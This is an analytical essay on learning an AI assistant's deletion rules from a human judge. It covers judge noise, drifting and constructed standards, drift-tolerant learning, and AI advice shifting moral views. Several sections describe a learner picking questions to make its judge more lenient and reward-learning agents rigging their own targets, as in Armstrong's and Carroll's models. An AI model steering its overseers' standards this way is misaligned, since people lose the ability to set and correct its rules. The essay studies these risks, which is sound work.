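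The learner could allow some disagreements between the rule and the judge. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, a correct rule would disagree with about 15 of 300 verdicts on average, and a rule that is wrong in 1% of cases would disagree with about 18. But chance typically moves these totals up or down by about four, so the learner can hardly tell the two rules apart. It would need roughly 6,900 tests to do so with a 5% risk of a mistake in each direction. It would also need to know the judge's error rate very precisely, because underestimating that rate by one percentage point has almost the same effect as a 1% error in the rule.

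Structured errors can make a bad rule pass. In that case the tests limit only how far the rule is from the judge's verdicts, and her own error has to be added:

$$\text{error of the rule} \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{P} + \text{error of the judge}$$

If the judge means rule A but checks only the first deletion, rule B passes every test, no matter how many the learner runs. Yet B is wrong about 41% of traces with exactly ten events. Running more tests reduces the first term but not the second.

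### Forty-four wrong rules caught, then three of 135

Roy and Huang measured how many of their learner's wrong formulas random tests would expose. They used a simulated teacher that never gave a wrong verdict, and a version of the learner that stops after comparing its formula with only three rivals and often ends with a wrong one. They then tested each final formula on new random traces.

| Setting | Wrong formulas | Caught within 60 tests | Caught within 300 tests |
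|---|---|---|---|
| Free traces, where events can come in any order | 44 | 44 | not needed |
| Simulated worlds | 135 | 3 | 21 |

On free traces, 30 tests were enough to catch 38 of the 44 wrong formulas. In the simulated worlds, the learner caught all 15 wrong formulas within 300 tests in a puzzle where the agent needs a key to open a door, but only 6 of 105 on the office floor and none of 15 in the taxi world.

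The difference probably comes from how random behaviour looks in each setting. A free trace is a random string of events, so any short combination soon appears. In the simulated worlds, Roy and Huang generated each trace by having an agent take an average of ten random actions. An agent moving randomly around an office seldom fetches the coffee and then takes it to the right room. If the formula is wrong only about what should happen after that, most tests will miss the error.

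The wrong formulas that passed the tests disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random runs, according to a separate estimate from 20,000 runs. At that error rate, 300 tests would catch such a formula at most 45% of the time. The tests therefore worked as the theory predicts, but these formulas, though nearly always right on random runs, were wrong about tasks that a working robot would carry out all the time.

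Comparing the formula with all its remaining rivals worked far better and always found the target. In the simulated worlds, this took an average of 1.8 to 3.8 more verdicts per run than stopping after three rivals, depending on the order of comparison. With a few chosen traces, the learner thus found the target, which it usually could not do with 300 random ones. The learner works out these traces from the two formulas being compared, so it doesn't matter how rarely they occur by chance.

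### Leaving the search to a machine

When the learner compares rival rules, the judge no longer has to answer equivalence queries or search for counterexamples. She sees cdd and says whether it is forbidden, without needing to know that her answer distinguishes rule A from rule B. But she still has to answer correctly, and the traces that distinguish reasonable rules are often the ones people find hardest to judge.

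Siu and colleagues suggest another way to avoid the bias towards approval, which is to show a judge several rules and ask which one is valid, so that she can't say yes to all of them. But if she sees only the text of A and B, she still has to work out where they differ, so it would make sense to show her cdd as well. No experiment has compared these ways of asking.

Hurley and colleagues propose that software should look for edge cases and show them to the person checking the rule. In signal temporal logic, a program can calculate by how wide a margin a path satisfies a formula, so it could pick out varied paths that only just obey the rule. This seems promising for rules about distances and speeds, where a path that passes very close to an obstacle is worth checking. It is less clear what "only just" would mean for permissions. Rule B, for example, permits cdd as fully as cd. The judge also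 has to recognise a bad case, and her criteria may change as she looks through the examples.

Programs can be very good at finding counterexamples when they have access to the target rule. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, had language models infer regular expressions, text patterns that can express the same rules as finite automata. After each guess, a program built automata for the guess and the target and returned strings on which they differed. It also grouped similar strings, so that one counterexample could represent many. This feedback, together with prompts to reflect on and repair each guess, raised the success rate on the hardest problems from 3.2% to 38.1% in one collection and from 38.9% to 74.1% in another.

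That program could find every difference because it already had the right answer, which a learner relying on a human judge does not have. Liu and colleagues point out that a teacher can also work from partial knowledge, such as test cases or properties that the target must have. For the deletion assistant, someone might write down that an unconfirmed deletion is always forbidden and that one deletion straight after a confirmation is always allowed. A program could then check every proposed rule against both statements without asking the judge again. It would reject C. It would accept both A and B, because neither statement covers a second deletion.

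People therefore still have to supply the properties, and they can leave one out just as they can overlook a gap in a list of prohibitions. Language models might suggest some of the properties. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that conditions they wrote from descriptions of code caught one in eight real bugs in a large collection of Java projects. Some of these bugs had been missed by an established automatic tool, so such suggestions are worth having, even though they missed most of the bugs.

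Comparing rivals has the same problem, because someone must first decide which events a trace records. If the traces record only c and d, no comparison will reveal a rule about which files the assistant may delete.

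## Standards that form while people are being questioned

The methods described so far assume that the judge already has a standard, even if some verdicts don't match it. Many psychologists think that people often have no such standard until someone asks, and then build one from whatever the question brings to mind. Paul Slovic argued for this view in "The Construction of Preference" (1995). If it applies to prohibitions, a judge who sees cdd for the first time may not yet have a verdict for the learner to discover.

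Slovic's main evidence is preference reversal, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated with gambles. One bet offers an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. Another offers a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Many people choose the first bet when offered both, yet set a higher selling price on the second. The usual explanation is that choosing makes people think about the chance of winning, while setting a price makes them think about the amounts.

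Random mistakes about a fixed preference can't easily explain this, because the opposite reversal is much rarer. People could still have fixed preferences if one of the two methods is biased and the other shows what they really want, but the answers alone don't show which method is biased.

### Noise, discovery or creation

Suppose a judge permits cdd on Monday and forbids it on Friday. There are at least three possible explanations:

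- Noise: she has a stable standard and had a lapse on one of the two days.
- Discovery: she realised that a principle she already held, such as "ask before doing anything irreversible", rules out the second deletion.
- Creation: she had no view about second deletions until the questions made her form one, and other questions might have led her to a different view.

One could separate these by randomly dividing 100 people who do similar work. Half judge traces in which the second deletion destroys something valuable, and the other half judge traces in which it removes junk. A month later, everyone judges the same new traces twice.

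| Explanation | The judge's later answers | Judges who saw different examples |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | vary around her old standard | have the same standard on average |
| Discovery | keep to the new standard | arrive at the same standard |
| Creation | keep to the new standard | arrive at different standards |

The month's delay matters because a difference that appears straight after the examples might fade. Agreement between the groups would be weaker evidence than disagreement, since people from the same workplace might all invent the same rule. The test works only for groups because nobody can question the same judge twice from the same starting point, so it may be impossible to tell whether one person discovered her standard or created it.

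Another view falls between treating inconsistent answers as noise and treating standards as created by the questioning. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people hold a mixture of considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. That mixture may stay the same while the answers vary. For example, a judge might always care about both lost files and pointless interruptions, but forbid cdd on days when she has just lost a file.

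### When violations become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, came close to this kind of test. They wrote short proposals for experiments on people and sorted them into ethical, ambiguous and unethical ones using ratings from an online panel. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it is a remedy for itching.

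Eighty-four students then acted as an ethics board, and each approved or rejected 240 proposals. For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the others, this share began to fall after 96 proposals and was about 4% for the last 72. These students rejected more ambiguous proposals at the end than at the beginning. The students who saw a constant mix judged such proposals about the same way throughout.

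The researchers used coloured dots instead of ethical questions to test whether people could resist this effect. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call some purple dots blue, even when they knew in advance that blue dots would become less common. In another experiment, with 91 students, the researchers told some to give the same answer whenever they saw the same colour again, and some could also win $10 for being among the five most consistent. The offer of money reduced the effect by about 30% on the researchers' statistical measure, and the instructions alone didn't reduce it at all. When blue dots became more common, participants called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

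Noise can't explain these results, because the standard moved in a predictable direction and only when the mix changed. The students probably weren't discovering a standard they already held either, because both groups should then have moved towards it, whatever mix of proposals they saw. They may have created a stricter standard as they went along. Or ambiguous proposals may just have looked worse by contrast after a run of harmless ones, an effect that might disappear by the next day. Each participant's answers came from a single session, so we can't tell from these experiments which happened.

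Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a theory that fits the contrast explanation, in which people judge a case partly by where it ranks among the cases they have seen recently. They cite a 2022 follow-up in which Levari reduced or removed the effect by widening the range of the rare cases, so that ambiguous ones kept the same relative position.

### How general is the effect?

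The effect seems to depend heavily on the task. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reviews two opposite tendencies. People usually become more reluctant to report something as it becomes rarer if they learn after each answer whether they were right, or if they know from the start how rare it is. Levari's effect appears most reliably when people have neither kind of information and no clear standard to judge by, as with shades of blue. With somewhat clearer standards, such as whether two photographs show the same face, some studies found a shift like Levari's and at least one found no significant change.

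In their own experiment, Lyu and colleagues asked 25 people without medical training to pick out abnormal blood cells, which made up half of the images at first and a fifth later. With feedback, participants became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal as such cells became rarer. Participants who had already done the task with feedback showed no significant change once the feedback stopped. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people without feedback shifted slightly in the direction Levari would predict, but the shift wasn't statistically significant.

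Attempts to repeat earlier experiments have had mixed results too. Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology studies, repeated one that had found that women shown more and more thin bodies became more likely to call other bodies overweight. The original study had 419 participants and found a clear effect. The repeat had 201 and found an effect in the same direction, but it was about a seventh of the size and not statistically significant. Clearer Thinking doesn't count this as strong evidence against the effect, because the design included few bodies that people found hard to classify. On FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page, a researcher reported in March 2026 that a student's online attempt to repeat the first dot experiment had failed, but this informal comment gives no details and so adds little. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept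 Change*, note that some people, particularly older adults, don't show the effect.

Albrecht and Spektor use results like these to question whether the effect is a basic feature of human thought. They point out that changing the share of thin bodies affected women's judgments of women's bodies but not men's judgments of men's, which suggests that social expectations play a part. Their point is fair, although according to its title, the study of men found that changing the share of muscular bodies did bias them.

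Their second argument is less convincing. They trained a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories and found that when one category became rare, the network missed 39% of the items in it, the opposite of Levari's effect. But the network had learned from correct labels, which are a form of feedback, and people who get feedback also tend to miss items in a rare category.

None of these later studies used ethical questions, so they didn't directly retest the result about research proposals. Still, a judge answering a query learner is in much the same position as Levari's students. She gets no feedback, doesn't know how common violations are and has no agreed measure to consult. An efficient learner also stops asking about obvious violations once it has learned to classify them, so they become rare as the questioning goes on.

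A doubtful case may look worse when the cases around it are harmless, but a judge's standard may also become more lenient if she keeps seeing the same violation. In *Repetition and Morality in Daily Life*, Pillai reports texting 607 people news headlines about corporate wrongdoing. After 15 days, they rated the wrongdoings they had seen repeatedly as less unethical than new ones.

### Graders who changed their criteria

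The study in this literature closest to judging an AI agent's behaviour is *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), in which people graded a language model's output. It introduced EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for good output and writes automatic checks for them. Users mark outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks that best match their marks. Nine practitioners who used language models at work tried it on a model's responses to 100 tweets. The model had to name and describe up to three well-known people or things from each tweet, without listing hashtags.

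Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift and describe two kinds. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new type of bad output, and five reinterpreted a criterion they already had. For example, two participants began by failing any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

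Grading some outputs before choosing criteria helped, but participants who did this still refined their criteria as they graded more, and some went back to change earlier grades. One participant, deciding whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had said "#Nike", commented, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

That comment could describe discovery, since the participant may have had a reason for excluding hashtags that already implied an answer about "Nike". The change from "all" to "most" looks more like creation, because the participants seem to have relaxed their standard to suit what the model could do. But no second group graded a better or worse model, so we can't tell whether they would have relaxed it anyway. The study shows how such changes can happen without any carelessness, but with nine people and one task, it provides little evidence of how common they are.

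Consistent answers don't prove that a standard has stayed the same. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, because they wanted to match their earlier grades. If a judge does this after changing her mind about cdd, her record will be perfectly consistent, and the learner will infer that her old standard still applies.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

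A judge's own account may not show whether she already held a standard or formed it during questioning. She may say, "I always meant to forbid that", but experiments on choice blindness suggest treating such explanations with caution. In these experiments, people make a choice, the researcher secretly swaps it for the alternative, and many then give reasons for choosing the option they had rejected.

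Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online workers each judge 20 pairs of replies from an AI system. After some of the choices, a new page showed the chosen reply and asked for a reason. Four times per worker, the page showed the rejected reply instead. Workers explicitly objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One worker had preferred an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. After the swap, the worker praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

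People probably noticed more of the swaps than the 91% figure suggests. The page displayed only one reply, so workers had to remember the other, and some may have noticed the swap but not mentioned it. Nine people who hadn't objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. The workers also may not have cared much about these replies. Their choices matched the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Wu cites earlier work on moral and political attitudes in which people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps during the task, so people notice more when they have views of their own.

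Even so, this is good evidence that a judge can explain a verdict fluently without having had the reason beforehand. Wu also cites studies in which swaps changed people's later choices and voting intentions. Those results support creation more directly, because the new preference began with a choice the person had never made.

Wu then tested how much unreliable labels damage a reward model, a program that learns from people's comparisons to score an AI system's replies. Wu deliberately reversed some of the labels in a training set of about 160,800 existing comparisons. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected replies, while a larger model's gap halved at 33%.

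Ordinary accuracy tests barely reveal the damage when few labels are wrong. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. With half of them reversed, the labels carried no information. When Wu used a model trained on those labels to pick the best of up to 64 replies, its picks were no better than random, but the scores it gave them kept rising as the number of replies grew. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons did far more harm than reversing those on the clearest 30%, and people tend to be least consistent on close comparisons.

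These results don't show that 91% of labels, or any other particular share, are wrong. In the experiment with people, the swap came after the choice, so an ordinary system would have recorded each worker's original choice. In the training experiment, Wu reversed the labels. The two experiments are connected only if people's original choices are also unstable, which the choice-blindness experiment suggests but doesn't measure.

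### Does a changeable answer still count?

Ghafouri and colleagues go furthest, arguing that many labels used to train AI systems may not express a preference at all. They propose checking for one before deciding how to combine people's answers. A genuine preference should be stable over time and across equivalent wordings, fit the person's related views and help predict their behavior. They would consider excluding answers that fail every test.

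In the harm ratings the researchers studied, the typical rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than a third of the pairs of similar requests. Some of these gaps may have been correct, because the researchers thought the two requests should get different scores in more than half of the comparisons.

Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that inconsistent answers can be informative. If someone prefers one reply to another in 75% of contexts, they say, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference, since legitimate considerations may matter more to that person in some contexts than in others. They object to treating all variation this way, because some people have no preference and others respond to irrelevant features, such as the order of the options.

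This distinction is hard to apply to prohibitions, because someone has to decide which features should matter. A judge who forbids cdd in a company archive but permits it in a folder of downloads is being consistent. She cares where the files are, and the trace leaves that out, so the learner should record it. If she forbids cdd only when it comes after ten harmless traces, most people would call that a distortion. It is harder to classify her answer if she forbids cdd only after reading about an accident in which an assistant deleted someone's research, because the accident may have biased her or may have taught her what can go wrong. The consistency tests would detect the change in all three cases, but they wouldn't show how the learner should respond to it.

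The tests miss some differences between judges. If one judge takes "harmful" to mean "likely to hurt someone" and another takes it to mean "offensive", each may be perfectly consistent while applying a different standard.

### How far back to look

A learner can compromise between a judge's newest answer and her most common one by counting only her last $m$ answers. The best window size $m$ depends on how noisy her answers are and how fast her standard changes.

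Suppose the assistant may delete up to a certain number of files after each confirmation. To find this limit, the learner shows the judge a long log with one confirmation and many deletions, and asks her to mark the first deletion that goes too far. It uses different logs so that she can't just repeat herself. Her answers scatter around her current limit with a standard deviation of six files, and the limit falls by 0.2 files with each question. The learner estimates the limit by averaging her last $m$ answers.

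Averaging reduces the noise to $6/\sqrt{m}$. The answers in the window are $(m-1)/2$ questions old on average, so the estimate lags behind her current limit by $0.2(m-1)/2$ files. The last column combines the noise and the lag as the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Answers used | Noise (files) | Lag (files) | Typical total error (files) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
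| 12 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 19.9 | 19.9 |

A window of about 12 is best. In general, if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the standard moves by $\delta$ per question, the best window is roughly

$$m \approx \left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

If the limit moved eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long, or three answers. If it didn't move at all, the learner should use every answer, and 200 of them would reduce the error to 0.4 files. A learner that uses all 200 answers while the limit is moving is off by about 20 files, whereas one that uses only 12 when the limit is fixed is off by 1.7. A learner that doesn't know whether the limit is moving is therefore safer here using too few answers than too many.

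### How much drift a learner can tolerate

David Helmbold and Philip Long studied the general problem in 1994. In their setting, the learner sees random traces, each with a verdict that is correct under the judge's rule at that moment. The rule may change after every trace, but the old and new versions disagree on at most a fraction $\Delta$ of traces. The learner looks at a window of recent verdicts and picks the rule that contradicts the fewest of them. Helmbold and Long proved that it can keep its chance of misjudging the next trace down to $\varepsilon$ as long as

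$$\Delta \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{d\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of candidate rules is. It is the largest number of traces to which the candidates can give every possible combination of verdicts. For rules that only set a limit on deletions, $d$ is 1, because no such rule forbids ten deletions and permits twenty. For some kinds of rules, Helmbold and Long also proved that no method can tolerate drift faster than a constant times $\varepsilon^2/d$, so the window method is close to the best possible.

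A rough calculation shows where the square comes from. With $m$ verdicts, a learner typically makes an error of about $d/m$ even if the rule never moves. A verdict from $i$ questions ago is out of date with probability at most $i\Delta$, which averages about $m\Delta/2$ over the window. The total is

$$\frac{d}{m} + \frac{m\Delta}{2}$$

which is smallest when $m = \sqrt{2d/\Delta}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2d\Delta}$. To halve the error, the learner therefore needs a standard that moves a quarter as fast. In this calculation, with $d = 1$, an error of 5% is achievable if the standard changes on no more than one trace in 800 from one question to the next. For an error of 1%, it would have to be one in 20,000.

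The best window here grows or shrinks for the same reason as in the file example, but it follows a different formula because Helmbold and Long assume correct verdicts. Human lapses would require a longer window and reduce the amount of drift the learner can tolerate. Helmbold and Long also assume random traces, while a query learner picks traces that separate its remaining candidates. If the judge's standard changes mainly on difficult cases, $\Delta$ may be tiny for random traces and large for the ones the learner asks about.

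### Windows and rules that must be exact

When an old verdict drops out of the window, every rule that only this verdict had ruled out becomes a candidate again. This lets an elimination learner recover from an early mistake, but it also means the learner has to keep questioning the judge indefinitely. If it learned from cdd that the judge holds rule A and not rule B, it has to ask about cdd or a similar trace again before that verdict expires.

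The window must also include enough verdicts to single out a rule, which takes at least 23 in the largest of Roy and Huang's tests. If the judge's standard changes noticeably within 23 questions, her verdicts may fit no single standard she ever held. The learner can then, for instance, consider only simple rules or accept a rule that is approximately right.

People's standards can also change suddenly, as they did for the graders who went from "all" to "most". After a sudden change, a fixed window mixes two standards until the old answers have dropped out. Suppose the judge's limit drops from 40 files to 20 overnight, so that nine answers averaging 40 are followed by three averaging 20. In the example above, that difference would be five times what noise typically produces, so the learner could safely discard the nine old answers at once. A drop of three files would be much harder to notice,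 but it would also do less damage before the learner noticed it.

All these calculations assume the learner should learn the judge's current standard. That is reasonable if the judge has discovered what her principles imply, or if a law has changed. It is harder to defend if her latest answers are stricter only because the recent cases were mild. For the students on Levari's ethics board, a learner that uses only recent answers would adopt their stricter standard and discard the verdicts they gave while they were still seeing the full range of proposals.

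## When the learner's questions change the standard

Before the experiment began, Levari's team decided which proposals the students would see. A query learner chooses its questions as it goes, so it also determines which cases the judge has seen most recently when she reaches cdd. If those cases affect her verdict, the learner partly controls the rule it is trying to find.

The learner may choose its questions for an unrelated reason, such as eliminating as many candidate rules as possible, and make the judge's standard stricter or more lenient as a side effect. But if it gains more from one verdict than from the other, it has an incentive to ask questions that make that verdict more likely.

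### An invented example

Suppose a judge sees one of two series of traces before she judges cdd. If the traces show assistants deleting files that people still needed, she forbids cdd with probability 0.7. If they show users losing patience with requests for confirmation, she forbids it with probability 0.4.

The learner is also the assistant, and its designers reward it for finished jobs. If she permits cdd, it finishes ten clean-up jobs out of ten. If she forbids it, it finishes six, because some users never answer the second request. On average, the number of jobs it finishes after each series is

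$$\text{lost files: } 0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 6 = 7.2$$

$$\text{impatient users: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 6 = 8.4$$

The learner therefore gains 1.2 jobs by showing her the impatient users. This can happen even when every trace is real and the judge honestly reports what she thinks when she answers. If the learner tries both series at random and its training reinforces whatever came before a high score, it will use the second series more and more, even without a plan or any idea of how people think.

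Rewarding the learner for accuracy instead would not entirely solve the problem. It can predict the judge's verdict correctly 70% of the time by guessing "forbidden" after showing her the lost files, but at best 60% of the time, by guessing "permitted", after showing her the impatient users. It would therefore show her the lost files, which would make her stricter.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

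*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while acting on what they have learned so far. The goal is a reward function, which scores every complete history of actions and observations. A learning process specifies how likely each reward function is to be the right one, given a history.

A learning process is riggable if the agent can change, on average, which reward function it will end up with by changing how it acts. It is unriggable if the expected reward function

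$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, where a policy is a way of choosing actions, $h$ is a complete history and $R$ is the reward function. This must hold from every point in the process, not just at the start. The learner in the invented example has a riggable process, because its choice of series changes the chance of a strict rule from 0.7 to 0.4.

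A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot alter. Its actions can then reveal those facts but not change the answer. If $\mu$ stands for a possible world, the condition is

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

and any process that fails it is influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the choice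 of parent doesn't make either career more likely. It is still influenceable, because that choice determines the career when the parents disagree.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse doesn't hold, but allowing for more possible worlds lets us turn any unriggable process into an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour. The agent can't change its target in the new process, but the target may not make sense. In one construction for the two parents, if both would say "banker", the child's aim is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

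An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide which side it plays, and it will be rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins instead. With or without the swap, the chance that the reward will be for white's victory is one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easy, so the agent makes the swap.

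A question order could work the same way. One order might lead a judge to forbid cdd in large clean-ups and permit it in small ones, and another might do the reverse. If the two kinds of job are equally common, she forbids cdd in half of all jobs under either order, but the learner gains by choosing the order that makes her forbid it where the learner loses least by not using it. Checking the overall share of "forbidden" verdicts would not reveal this.

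### Giving up value to fix the answer

Suppose the banker's reward is 10 and the doctor's is 1. The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother subtracts one point under either reward function.

| Action | Score if banking is right | Score if medicine is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns. But asking the mother makes banking the right answer, so the child gets 9, while asking the father makes medicine the right answer, so the child gets only 1. A child who maximises the final score therefore asks the mother and loses a point under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions leads to a sacrifice like this. The learner in the deletion example would similarly sacrifice up to 1.2 finished jobs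 to show the judge the impatient users, even if that series taught it nothing.

The researchers also trained agents on a small grid with a parent on each side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, it counted half of the banker's reward, so it went straight to the money and earned 4.9 points by its own estimate. Under the correct reward, the doctor's, it scored −0.1. A learner that treats cdd as half permitted when it has no answer has the same reason to avoid asking a strict judge.

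They propose defining the target by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. For example, someone could tell an agent to maximise the reward they would have written down if they had never switched it on. The agent can still write its own note, but doing so gives it no information about what the person would have written. For the deletion assistant, the target could be the verdict the judge would have given after a standard series of questions. The learner might estimate that verdict better by asking other questions, but it couldn't change the verdict.

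Someone still has to choose the standard series. In the grid experiments, the researchers defined the mother's answer as correct, so an agent that asked the nearer parent lost points whenever the parents disagreed. Armstrong and colleagues also think a process that lets people correct a system while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the remedy conflicts with allowing such corrections.

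### When the person changes

In the career example, the parents' answers may differ, but neither parent changes their mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose standard can change. It adds a "cognitive state" $\theta$, which covers the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect the person's evaluations. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions can change the state as well as the outside world.

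In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. At first, he rates this at −100. Once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up his ratings as he gives them, three rounds of exposure come to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him raises the total. But no policy is best for both the original Bob, who would never want to see the material, and the converted Bob, who would always want to. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

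They compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue for someone whose standard can change.

| Objective | Standard that scores each step | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standard at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's standard at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's standard at the start | Can lock it in, and may still change the person |
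| Natural shifts reward | The standards the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping the person improve on them, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current standard, with no influence allowed on how it develops | May leave little to do except nothing |
| Myopic reward | The current standard, looking one step ahead | Allows influence that pays immediately and makes the AI less capable |
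| Privileged reward | One standard that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it, and the AI may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

An AI might influence someone even if its designers hold it to that person's initial standard. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he is now miserable. The AI changes his standard because that is how it can satisfy the old one.

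ParetoUD allows a policy only if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as the AI doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward under standard $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. ParetoUD picks a passing policy that the AI cannot improve for one version without making it worse for another. In the deletion example, clearer descriptions of the traces might pass, because the strict and the lenient judge could both want them. Switching to the series that makes her more lenient would probably fail, because the strict judge would object. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

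Making the AI plan less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent it from influencing people. An AI that maximises only the next rating has no reason to convert Bob, because his first rating is −100. But it has a reason to show clickbait, which people rate well at first and later regret. Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples to show that each objective can fail, not how often. They also assume that the AI knows every possible standard and how its actions would change the judge's standard, so more data about the judge would not remove the problem.

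### How far AI advice moves moral verdicts

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an early experiment using answers that ChatGPT gave two weeks after its release in 2022. ChatGPT sometimes favoured sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes opposed it. Participants read one of its answers and then judged a trolley dilemma. In the footbridge version, the advice changed the majority verdict. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but the verdicts they said they would have given still depended on which advice they had read.

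In a second experiment, from May 2023, the same researchers tested whether the arguments mattered (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*). They removed the reasons from some answers and attributed some answers to a "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT. The table shows how many of the 1,269 participants thought it right to push the man off the bridge.

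| Advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |

Advice worked as well without reasons as with them. Both experiments counted only people who could later identify the advice and its source. In the first, this left 767 of 1,851 participants, so the effect may be smaller for people who pay less attention. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, studied 1,925 people and found that advice also affected some decisions outside morality, though it had particularly little effect on decisions based on negative emotions.

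More recent experiments let people talk to the AI. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. The two groups started out alike, but afterwards they differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they favoured rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they favoured consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. People judged the same dilemmas each time, so the gaps could have lasted partly because people remembered their earlier answers.

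A second experiment, with 274 people, included a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot favoured rules 0.77 standard deviations more than that group did. The researchers also estimated that this change made people less willing to vote for any of 11 new policies, although the chatbot had not discussed those policies.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to change 53 people's ratings of immoral acts on a nine-point scale. When it argued for stricter judgments, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and were 7.0 two weeks later. In comparison conversations with no moral content, ratings stayed at about 5.4.

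The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, so its apparent influence in both directions could have another explanation. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle on a second attempt anyway, and the comparison ratings were already close to it. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. The test would have been more convincing if the chatbot had also pushed some ratings away from the middle.

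Other studies also found large changes. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after reading a language model's counterarguments, though the study had no comparison group that read counterarguments from a person. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 people in total, in which people talked to an AI about a real conflict. Those whose side the AI took rated their own behaviour as about one point more right than those whose side it didn't take.

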